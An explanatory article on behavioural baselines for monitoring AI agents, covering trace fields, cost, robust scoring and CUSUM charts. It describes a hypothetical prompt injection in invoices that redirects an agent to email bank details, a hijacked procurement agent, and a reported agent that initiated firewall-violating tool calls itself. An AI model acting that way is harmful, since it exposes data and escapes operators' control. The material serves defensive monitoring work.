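# Behavioural baselines for AI systems: telling attacks, errors, model drift and changed business conditions apart

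## What is a behavioural baseline, and which causes must it help to separate?

A behavioural baseline describes how an AI system normally behaves: which data it reads, which tools it uses, how long it runs, what it costs and how much it produces. Its operators compare its current behaviour with that description. A difference too large to be ordinary variation is an anomaly, which warrants investigation but does not by itself prove a fault or an attack. An attacker, a broken database, a new version of the underlying model or a new customer can each cause an anomaly, and each calls for a different response.

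Much of the current interest in baselines concerns AI agents, which are systems in which a language model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording agents' runs, gives the example of a model that fetches a customer's purchase history from a database to recommend products. The model can only read and write text, so it writes a request for the history in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Other tools send emails or complete financial transactions, so a tool call can have consequences well outside the conversation. A trace is the ordered record of one run, with its inputs, model calls, tool calls, results, times and costs.

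### A baseline for an invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to match suppliers' invoices to its orders. In a typical run, the agent makes six tool calls. It opens the invoice, looks up the supplier, fetches the order, fetches the delivery record, checks that nobody has already paid the invoice, and then either releases it for payment or passes it to a clerk with a short note.

The agent does this 400 times a day. Its median run (the middle one when the day's runs are sorted by size) takes 6 tool calls and 40 seconds, costs $0.12 and produces 400 output tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers usually charge by the token. Those medians and a list of the tools and databases the agent normally uses are enough for a simple baseline.

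This is a learned baseline, because the company computed it from past runs over a reference window, perhaps the previous four weeks. The company could also write a declared baseline, which sets out in advance what the agent should do. For example, the agent may read orders, deliveries and supplier records and release payments up to a certain sum, but may not email anyone outside the company. A learned baseline can expose departures that nobody thought to forbid, but whatever happened during the reference window counts as normal, including a fault or an attack already under way. A declared baseline avoids that problem but depends on its author's foresight. It can help judge whether nine tool calls are too many only if someone thought to set a limit.

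Learned baselines are much older than language models. In 1987 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesised that exploiting a weakness in a computer system requires using it abnormally, so abnormal patterns in the system's activity records can reveal a break-in. Her model kept statistical profiles of normal use, including logins, the programs people ran and the files they read, and compared new activity with them. A later system, NIDES, took the same approach. According to SRI, its statistical component learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote machines and the system as a whole, and flagged significant deviations as potential intrusions.

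That tradition treated an anomaly as either a security breach or a false alarm. This is too narrow for an AI agent, whose operator also wants to know about model changes and tool faults. The model can change without anyone touching the operator's own systems, and a fault in a tool can alter what the agent does next as well as whether it succeeds.

### Four causes and four responses

An attack is behaviour that someone deliberately causes to misuse the system. The response is to contain it, which means cutting the agent's access to email and payments, blocking the source, keeping the traces, and finding out what the attacker has already obtained. Containment usually has to start before the diagnosis is complete.

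An error is an unintended fault in software, data, a tool or a configuration, or a mistake by the agent itself. The operator fixes it and redoes the affected runs.

Model drift is a change in how the model responds to the same inputs, for instance after an update or a change in how the provider serves it. The operator re-tests the agent on tasks with known answers, then accepts the new behaviour or, if the provider still offers the earlier version, rolls back to it.

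Changed business conditions are legitimate changes in the work that reaches the system, such as new customers, seasons, prices or policies. If the agent is handling the new work properly, the operator has nothing to contain, repair or roll back, and updates the baseline.

The term "model drift" needs some care, because many people use it for something else. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines it as a loss of performance that occurs because real-world data has moved away from the data the model learned from. Its example is a fraud-detection model trained before the pandemic, which might do badly afterwards because people shop differently. But that model has not changed at all, and restoring last year's copy of it would achieve nothing. Here "model drift" means only a change in the model's own responses, and the fraud example counts as changed business conditions. (It is also a case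 where updating the baseline is not enough. The owner probably has to retrain the model.)

Now suppose that one Tuesday the invoice agent's medians rise from 6 tool calls to 9 and from $0.12 to $0.19. A few runaway runs could not do this, since a median hardly moves when a few values go wild. Around half of Tuesday's runs must have taken nine calls or more, so whatever happened touched a large part of the day's invoices. That still leaves at least four stories, all invented and all plausible:

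- An attacker has broken into the portal through which most suppliers send their invoices, and has added a line of white text to every document. It instructs the agent to look up the bank details of two other suppliers and email them to an outside address, which takes three extra calls. This is prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an agent reads, meant to redirect it.
- The order database has started to time out, and the agent typically asks for the same order four times before it gets an answer.
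- Overnight the provider replaced the model behind the same product name. The new version opens the invoice, the order and the delivery record a second time before it releases a payment.
- The purchasing department has agreed to take goods in part-deliveries. A typical invoice now covers four of them, and the agent correctly fetches four delivery records where it used to fetch one.

A learned baseline of call counts and costs flags all four in the same way. The declared rule against outside email would flag only the attack, and only because the rule's author happened to think of email.

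### What it costs to confuse them

If the company mistakes the part-deliveries for an attack and shuts the agent down, clerks needlessly have to match 400 invoices a day by hand. If it mistakes the database fault for model drift, it rolls back the model and the timeouts continue. The worst mistake is to take the attack for a change in the business, because the company then raises the baseline to nine calls and the theft of bank details counts as normal behaviour.

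*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the developers of an agent called ROME at first misidentified the cause of a firewall alert. The firewall had flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. They treated these as a misconfiguration or an outside break-in until they found in the model's logs that the agent itself had initiated the tool calls responsible.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a better documented case. In March and April 2026 users complained that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful, and some complained separately that they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. From the outside, the model seemed to have become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes in the product around the model, and reported that the API, which other software uses to access the model, was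 unaffected.

The first change, on March 4, reduced how much the model reasons by default before answering, because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed it on April 7. The second, on March 26, was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept discarding it on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The third, on April 16, was an instruction to keep answers short. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

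The second change is the most useful example for anyone who monitors costs. Discarding the reasoning also stopped requests from reusing stored text from earlier in the conversation, and that reuse keeps follow-up requests cheap. Anthropic believes this is why users reached their usage limits sooner. One bug therefore probably caused two complaints that looked unrelated, one about quality and one about usage limits. The company still took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The three changes had also affected different groups of users at different times, and the early complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

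Meanwhile, as Fortune (2026) reported, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and users complained of feeling "gaslit". It is hard to know how much of this came from the faults and how much from the wait for an explanation, though the complaint about gaslighting is about the explanation.

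By the definitions above, all three changes were errors, though two were deliberate settings with effects Anthropic had not wanted. However, the label can depend on who is applying it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier episode in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. For Anthropic, these were errors it could repair. A customer whose own agent ran on Claude would have seen model drift, because the same inputs sometimes produced worse responses and there was nothing on the customer's side to fix. That customer could only re-test, switch to another model or wait. It therefore makes sense to name the cause from the agent operator's position, since the point of naming it is to choose a response.

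### What official bodies recommend

Governments have begun to recommend behavioural baselines for agents. The fullest statement so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced it on May 1, 2026. The agencies advise operators to monitor running agents and detect anomalies "using rules or behavioural baselines", so that unusual patterns trigger an alert or a pause. They also advise checking an agent's current objectives against approved specifications before it acts, which amounts to a declared baseline, and keeping earlier versions so that operators can restore behaviour known to be good.

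However, the baseline recommendation is a single line in a long list. The agencies do not explain how to compute a baseline, how large a departure should trigger an alert, or how to tell an attack from the other causes. The last omission matters because their scenarios include both attacks that make an agent use up computing power and tool calls, and a small flaw in how several agents coordinate that multiplies tool calls with no attacker involved at the start.

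Another of the scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the actions carry a trusted identity and the logs look legitimate. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that a baseline can only help with attacks that make some recorded behaviour look different.

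The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists the missing method as an unsolved problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, names "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that researchers have explored too little or that gets too little attention. It lists the detection of drift and declining performance separately, as a known obstacle.

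They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. They then sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

This is decent evidence of what practitioners felt they lacked in mid-2025, but it does not test whether baselines work. The entry on baselines is thin because it cites no paper and rests on a few remarks from attendees, one of whom asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all. The attendees also wanted "deviation thresholds", meaning agreed limits beyond which someone must review or correct the system. Such thresholds determine only when to act, and in a separate discussion of incident response, Rao and colleagues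 quote an attendee who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

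## What is recorded about normal behaviour?

A baseline can describe only the behaviour that an agent's software records. Google's service for detecting anomalies in agents reads traces in the draft format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises operational records from software. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began exporting such traces in public beta in October 2026.

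A trace in this format consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a tool call or a model call. The span for a whole run contains the spans for its steps. The table shows part of the trace from an ordinary run by the hypothetical invoice agent.

| Part of the trace | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `invoke_agent` |
| Whole run | `gen_ai.agent.name` | invoice-matcher |
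| Whole run | `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2.3.0 |
| Whole run | `gen_ai.request.model` | model-a |
| Whole run | `gen_ai.response.model` | model-a-2026-09-14 |
| Whole run | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 59,500 |
| Whole run | `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` | 46,500 |
| Whole run | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 400 |
| Whole run | start and end | 09:14:05 to 09:14:45 |
| Whole run | the company's own fields | task: invoice match; prompt version: 14; user: accounts payable |
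| Third tool call | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
| Third tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` | fetch_order |
| Third tool call | `error.type` | absent, because the call succeeded |
| Third tool call | duration | 1.5 seconds |

The full trace has 14 spans: one for the run, six for the tool calls and seven for calls to the model. The software calls the model once to choose each tool and once more at the end to write a short summary.

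Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. On December 4, Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that the project still marks everything in the repository as in development, so field names can change. The database company Greptime (2026) lists earlier revisions in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. More recently, the name of the field for tokens written to a cache changed from `cache_creation` to `cache_write`.

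This matters for a baseline because a company might upgrade its recording software while its dashboard still looks up the old name. The count would then seem to fall to zero overnight, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed. The version of the recording software is therefore worth recording too.

### Data sources

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides a field to identify each database, document collection or website that an agent searches. Recording the query text and the retrieved documents is optional. The identifier should match the agent system's name for the source, which may differ from the database's own name, so an investigator who compares the agent's logs with the database's logs needs a list of matching names. The April 2026 version has no source field in the span that records a tool call. When the invoice agent reads the order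 database through a tool, investigators have to identify the source by the tool's name unless the company adds a field.

How much variation is normal depends on the agent. The invoice agent reads the same five sources in nearly every run (invoices, suppliers, orders, deliveries and payments), so a sixth is worth checking the first time it appears. A research agent that searches the web visits unfamiliar sites every day, so an unfamiliar site is almost no evidence of a problem.

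An agent may start reading a new data source because of an attack, a faulty configuration that points it at a test database, or a legitimate change such as a second warehouse with its own system. Model drift is more likely to change how often the agent reads each source, because the operator's permissions limit which sources it can reach.

Source identifiers are also coarse. In the hypothetical attack on the invoice agent, the bank details of the two other suppliers could well be in the supplier database, which the agent reads in every run. The list of sources would then stay the same, and only a record of which suppliers the agent looked up would reveal the theft.

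### Tool use

A tool-call span records the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if the call failed, the type of error, such as a timeout. The spans' start times show the order of the calls. By default, a span leaves out the arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool, such as an order number or an email address) and the results.

Some variation is harmless, such as when the invoice agent fetches the delivery record before the order or looks up a supplier twice. All four causes can lead to extra tool calls, but failed calls point more towards a broken tool, and calls to a tool the agent has never used before suggest an attack or a new release. An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI lists the sequence of an agent's actions and the error messages from failed tool calls among the things agencies may monitor.

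Behaviour can be unusual even when nothing fails. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent keeps calling the same listing tool, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent may break no explicit rule, and the user could be taking stock or stealing the catalogue. Every call names the same tool, so only the number of calls and the changing arguments make the run stand out.

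If a log omits the arguments of tool calls, an email to a supplier looks the same as an email to a thief. A call that returns the wrong order is also logged as a success if the tool raises no error.

### Duration

Because every span has a start and an end, an operator can separate the time spent in the model from the time spent in tools. In the sample run the model took 31 of the 40 seconds and the six tools took 9. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, the documentation of a product for managing agents, also lists the model's own response time separately from the total time and the time until the first token appears. The product compares current values with a 30-day baseline.

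A run's duration varies with the provider's load, the length of the documents and how much the model reasons. Some runs also wait hours for a person's approval, which hides variation from other causes unless the operator records that time separately. Tool faults and changes at the provider tend to affect duration the most. Longer documents also affect it, but an attack does so only if it adds work or slows the system.

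A run's total duration can hide a slowdown in a single call. If the order database took three times as long to answer, the sample run would last 43 seconds instead of 40, which nobody would notice, but the span for that call would grow from 1.5 seconds to 4.5.

Retries can distort these figures. Holloran recommends that a single span cover a model call and its automatic retries. If the retry code sits outside the span, a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single call that took less time than it did. A span that covers the retries includes the delay, but it shows the number of attempts only if the software also records it.

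### Cost

Traces record token counts, from which the operator calculates the cost. Holloran advises keeping prices in a separate table so that nobody has to rewrite old records when a price changes. The sample run's cost calculation shows why one token count is not enough.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation every time. Suppose the first call sends 4,000 tokens and each of the six later calls sends 1,500 more than the one before. The seven calls then send 59,500 tokens in total, but only 13,000 of them are new. The provider has cached the other 46,500 from earlier calls and charges less for them.

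Take hypothetical prices of $6 per million new input tokens, $0.60 per million cached ones and $30 per million output tokens, and ignore any extra charge for writing to the cache:

- new input: 13,000 tokens cost $0.078
- cached input: 46,500 tokens cost $0.028
- output: 400 tokens cost $0.012

The run costs about $0.12 in total. If the cache stopped working, the provider would charge full price for all 59,500 input tokens and the run would cost about $0.37. The cost would triple even though the agent made the same calls in the same order and wrote the same text. This is probably how the Claude Code bug used up users' limits.

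Providers also count input tokens differently. According to Holloran, OpenAI includes cached tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out and reports them separately. A company that copied these fields straight into its dashboard would record 59,500 input tokens for the sample run with OpenAI's method and at most 13,000 with Anthropic's. If it switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, its input would appear to fall by more than three quarters. OpenTelemetry calls for the figure that includes cached tokens, so a company using Anthropic has to add them before the data reaches its dashboard.

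In normal use, cost varies mostly with document length and the number of steps. Broken caching, retries after tool faults and longer reasoning by the model can all raise it, and so can a legitimate run of complicated invoices. A provider's price rise increases the cost in dollars but not the number of tokens. Small attacks are hard to detect from cost. One extra email adds one tool call and one model call, which comes to about two cents at the prices above, and the difference between a short invoice and a long one could easily be larger.

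### Output volume

Output can be text, which traces measure in tokens, or completed actions, such as payments released and emails sent. OpenTelemetry has fields for the number of tokens and for why the model stopped, which shows whether it finished its answer or hit a length limit, but the company has to count completed actions itself.

Volume normally follows the working week and the end of the month. New customers change the number of runs, while a new model or a change to its instructions is more likely to change the output of each run. A daily total combines the number of runs with the output of each, so it helps to record them separately. Greptime also lists reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before it answers, among the additions in release 1.41. If the operator cannot separate these from other tokens, a model that reasons for longer seems to write longer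 answers.

Volume doesn't measure quality, since a note approving the wrong payment can be as long as one approving the right payment. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends also measuring results. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests task completion rates and escalation rates (how often an agent hands a case to a person). AWS says subtle drift appears first in behavioural measures like these, but gives no figures to support this.

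### The context around the signals

A trace should include the versions of the model, prompt, tools and configuration. A change in behaviour, such as nine tool calls instead of six, is hard to interpret without knowing what else was different that day.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the agent requested and the exact model that answered. With both, a company can detect when a different model is answering under the same product name, but not a change that keeps the exact model name the same, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August 2025. Prompts and tool definitions are harder to track because OpenTelemetry advises against recording either by default. A company can instead record a version number or a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does.

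If an agent shares an account with other software, the database's log doesn't show which of them ran a query. Google gives every agent a unique cryptographic identity that links its actions to its permissions, according to PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof*. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, describes Microsoft's equivalent, a directory entry for each managed agent with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. The trace also needs to identify the user the agent is working for and the type of task. The agent-run span in the April 2026 version of the conventions has no field for either, so the sample trace includes the company's own fields.

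The last piece of context is a dated log of deployments and business events, which an investigator can compare with the start of an anomaly. AWS recommends showing deployments on the same dashboards as anomalies. Software can usually log its own deployments, but the purchasing department's decision to accept part-deliveries might exist only in an email to a supplier, so someone has to be responsible for recording it.

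### Separate baselines for agents and tasks

Agents do such different work that one set of limits cannot suit them all. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections. It suggests tracking a customer-support agent's outgoing emails and its lookups that cross from one customer to another. For a coding agent, it suggests tracking the commands the agent runs and how often it saves changes to the code.

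One agent can also do several jobs. Suppose the invoice agent still handles 400 invoices a day but also starts answering 100 supplier questions about late payments, each of which takes 20 tool calls. In a combined baseline, an invoice that takes 15 calls would look unremarkable, though that is far from normal for an invoice. If questions grew to more than half of all runs, the combined median would jump from 6 calls to 20, even if the agent handled both jobs exactly as before. Separate baselines solve both problems, but each uses fewer runs, which makes its normal variation harder to estimate.

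### Gaps in the records

Evidence about a single run is usually spread across several places. The operator has the trace, the model provider has the bill, and the database and the mail server each keep a log. Even recording a complete trace takes work, because developers build agents with many frameworks (ready-made software for running agents) and each needs its own recording code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers have to find places to attach this code, translate the framework's operations into the standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. In November the project was testing whether a team of AI agents could do much of this, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

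Some actions never reach the trace. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording code by hand for tools that the automatic recording misses, and a tool they overlook leaves no span. An agent can also start another agent that runs briefly elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see such an agent's network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

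Privacy and storage limits prevent operators from recording everything. Prompts, arguments and results are the most useful fields for an investigator, but they are large and often confidential. For the invoice agent they would include bank details, which would give attackers a reason to steal the log. OpenTelemetry therefore omits instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator chooses to include them. Where volumes are large or the data is sensitive, it recommends storing this content separately under its own access controls and keeping only a reference in the trace. Some operators also save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. Sampling one run in ten is enough to estimate a median from 400 runs a day, but it carries a 90% chance of losing a single unusual run.

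An attacker who controls an agent may be able to alter its logs, especially if it is a coding agent that can run commands on the machine where those logs are stored. The operator can reduce this risk by sending records straight to a store that the agent cannot change, and by keeping evidence from other systems. For example, if a mail server's log shows a message from the agent but the agent's trace has no matching tool call, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. AWS advises capturing an agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations before cutting off its access, so that investigators do not have to rely on the agent's own logs.

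Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that uses outside evidence of this kind, including audit logs from databases and from the system that manages permissions. Google Cloud says the service keeps the data it collects only in memory and discards it after analysis unless it finds an incident. The service therefore does not build up a history of normal behaviour for later comparison.

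### What current products record

By default, Google records the number of requests to an agent, its response times, and the processor and memory time it uses, according to Google Cloud's *Set up monitoring*. These figures don't cover tools or data sources. Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, analyses sessions in three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions, a more compute-intensive layer uses reasoning to assess those sessions and produces an explanation of the result, and a third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Each finding has a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly, according to Google Cloud's reference documentation. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not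 slow the agent down, but an action may be complete before anyone sees the alert.

The service works only with agents that run on Google's own platform, use its Python development kit and keep their logs in the United States. The operator must also record prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry omits by default. Agents that do not meet these requirements do not appear in the list of monitored agents, so the list is not a complete inventory of a company's agents.

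Google's risk categories cover attacks and errors, sometimes in the same category. "Resource exhaustion", for example, includes deliberate and runaway use of computing power or tokens. Model drift and changed business conditions have no categories of their own. Google Cloud says the analysis can distinguish complex business logic from unauthorised action, but gives no accuracy figures. Pogorelec reported that Google is also working on letting customers define what counts as an anomaly in their business and test those definitions on past traffic.

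Microsoft's Defender collects data through Agent 365, the company's system for managing agents. Scalzi lists three kinds of agents that it covers: agents built with Microsoft's own tools, other agents built with the Agent 365 development kit, and agents on employees' computers. Protection for these local agents was still in beta in November 2026 and supported four coding products, including Claude Code. If a local agent has no monitoring interface, Defender can inspect its network requests instead. Administrators can also let Defender collect snippets of users' prompts. Microsoft says it removes sensitive information from them. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Defender can inspect each tool call before it runs and block it. The system doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose activity goes into a separate audit log.

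A survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI suggests that many companies do not yet have usable baselines. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at setting up and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for people's sign-ins. Asked where they would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% chose AI agents, more than three times the share for the next most common answer.

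Abnormal AI sells behavioural security software, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. The respondents also rated their own organisations, and their answers were somewhat inconsistent. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts that software and agents use) than from people, but fewer kept baselines for agents and other software than for people's sign-ins.

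## How is normal computed, and when is a departure large enough to matter?

To compute a learned baseline, an operator chooses a reference window, removes periods with known problems, groups comparable runs, and summarises each group in a few numbers. The operator then needs a rule for how far a new value can depart from the baseline before someone investigates. Most such rules come from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart proposed the first control chart in 1924 (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020, *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*). A control chart plots a measurement over time between limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses.

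### From traces to a reference sample

If the invoice agent works only on weekdays, a four-week window contains 20 working days and about 8,000 runs. The window should be long enough to include the usual cycles of work, but short enough that the model, prompt and tools stay the same throughout.

A change log helps meet the second condition but can't guarantee it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked the measured quality of an agent in production and found that most of the movement happened between batches with no logged deployment. Nothing in the log explained one step change in late May. The cause may have been a change the log didn't cover, such as an edit to prompts stored outside the code repository. It is therefore sensible to compare the first half of the window with the second before using either.

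Next the operator removes known incidents, such as a day when the order database was down. CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, lets operators exclude deployments and unusual events from the data it learns from, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection* (2026). Azure's equivalent removes prolonged outages automatically, according to Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*.

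Removing every odd-looking day makes the work look steadier than it really is, so the limits come out too tight. *An overview of Phase I analysis for process improvement and monitoring* (2014) also warns against reducing this stage to a chart that sorts observations into good and bad, because people would miss useful lessons about the process.

Runs then need grouping by task and by weekday or hour. If Mondays brought 700 invoices and other days 325, the average would still be 400 a day. A Wednesday with 700 invoices would look normal in a pooled baseline, though no earlier Wednesday had brought nearly that many. But a four-week window contains only four Wednesdays, which is too few to estimate how much Wednesdays vary. One compromise is to subtract each weekday's typical value from that day's count, then estimate the spread from all 20 differences together.

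### Why medians and logarithms

Cost and duration cannot fall below zero, but an agent that gets stuck can keep running and spending for a long time, so both distributions have a long upper tail. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents built on eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the ratio reached 30. Durations are also skewed. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test of small coding agents, one set of runs had a median of 62 seconds but a mean of 78 because a few runs took much longer.

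The best evidence for using logarithms comes from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026). Smékal ran a coding agent 2,700 times on five tasks, with 15 repeats of every combination of task description and reasoning effort. Costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 between repeats, meaning that roughly two thirds fell between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so it is nearly constant on a logarithmic scale, and the same limit works for cheap and expensive tasks.

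If the invoice agent varied by the same factor around $0.12, about two thirds of its runs would cost between $0.09 and $0.16, and nearly all would cost between $0.05 and $0.29. Its real spread would probably be wider, because it handles a different invoice each time. A single run at $0.19 is therefore not unusual, but a daily median of $0.19 is very unusual, because chance differences between 400 runs mostly cancel out.

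Medians and logarithms can also hide the most expensive runs. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) constructs an example from the measured costs of a financial research agent on 18 questions. If the twelve cheapest questions became 30% cheaper and the three most expensive became 60% more expensive, the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) would fall by about 15% while the total bill rose by 11%. The operator should therefore also record the total and a high quantile. If 30 of the invoice agent's 400 daily runs got stuck in a loop and cost $1.20 each, the median would stay near $0.12, but the daily bill would rise by about $32 and the 95th percentile, the cost that at most 20 runs exceed, would rise to $1.20.

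### Scoring one unusual day

To judge Tuesday's median of $0.19, the company compares it with the daily medians in the reference window. A robust score does this in a way that a few bad days cannot distort:

z = (x − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the new value and m is the median of the reference values. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the reference values' distances from m. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of the standard deviation, usually written σ (sigma).

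Suppose the median costs on nine days, sorted by size, were $0.112, $0.114, $0.115, $0.119, $0.120, $0.122, $0.124, $0.126 and $0.131. The middle value is $0.120. The distances from it, sorted, are 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.005, 0.006, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.011, so the MAD is $0.005 and the scale is 1.4826 × 0.005 = $0.0074. Tuesday's cost was $0.07 above the middle value, so its score is 0.07 / 0.0074, or about 9.4. On a logarithmic scale the score would be a little over 7, which is still far outside the usual range.

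Suppose the agent's cache had failed on the most expensive of those days, raising that day's median from $0.131 to $0.37, and nobody had removed the day from the window. The mean would rise to $0.147 and the standard deviation to $0.084, putting Tuesday only half a standard deviation above normal. The window's median and MAD would not change, so Tuesday would still score 9.4.

The scale has to come from the daily medians. If runs were independent and varied by Smékal's factor of 1.34, the median of 400 of them would vary by only about $0.002 from day to day. Real medians vary more because invoices that arrive together are alike in some ways, for example when a large supplier sends its monthly batch. A company that calculated its limits from the spread of single runs would set them much too tight.

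The formula also fails for a signal that hardly ever changes. The invoice agent's median number of tool calls is six nearly every day, so the MAD is zero and the score would divide by zero. The share of runs with more than six calls is a better signal.

There is no agreed cut-off. A common rule of thumb is to treat a score beyond 3.5 as an outlier, but hyperfine, a tool for timing computer programs, uses 10. With a cut-off of 10, the invoice agent's score for Tuesday would fall just within the normal range.

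### Small changes that last

A control chart with limits three standard deviations either side of normal gives a false alarm on 0.27% of checks, or about one in 370, if the values are independent and normally distributed. It works well for big jumps but is slow to detect small, lasting ones. Suppose the median cost rises permanently by 0.75 standard deviations, from $0.120 to about $0.126. The chart would take 82 daily checks on average to detect the change, according to a table in *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP. The chance of an alarm in the first ten days is about 12%. Microsoft similarly warns that its own thresholds suit significant deviations and probably won't trigger an alert when behaviour changes slowly.

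The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures until together they become convincing. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, credits the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and gives the version for upward changes:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The running sum S starts at zero. Each day the operator adds that day's score z and subtracts an allowance k, so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up. If S falls below zero, it resets to zero. An alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen level h.

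Take k = 0.25 and h = 5. With noise set aside, the lasting rise of 0.75 adds 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 a day. The sum is 0.5 on the first day and 1.0 on the second, and it reaches 5 on the tenth. Real data are noisy, but an approximation that Bourazas takes from the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of checks before an alarm:

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

With these settings and no real change, the formula gives about 142 checks between false alarms. Replacing k with 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 gives the delay after a real rise of 0.75, which is about 10 checks. One false alarm in 142 checks is more than a three-sigma chart produces. Raising h to 6.7 reduces the rate to one in 370 and lengthens the delay to about 14 checks, still far fewer than the three-sigma chart's 82.

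Bourazas recommends setting k to half the change that the operator most wants to detect, so a k of 0.25 is tuned to a change of half a standard deviation. The sum also gives a rough date for the change, which is just after the sum was last zero.

These figures assume that each day is independent of the one before. If a backlog of complicated invoices takes several days to clear, costs stay high for those days and the sum climbs even though nothing is wrong. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values raises the false alarm rate from one in 200 checks to one in 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's value from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

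Many monitoring systems instead use an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives older observations less weight. When both are tuned to the same false-alarm rate, it detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation about as fast as a CUSUM, in just over 10 checks, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. But *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns about averages whose weights fade with clock time. With a half-life of one hour, the average covers thousands of actions for an agent that acts every second, but consists almost entirely of the latest action for an agent that acts once a day. A CUSUM advances one step per observation, so how often the agent acts does not matter.

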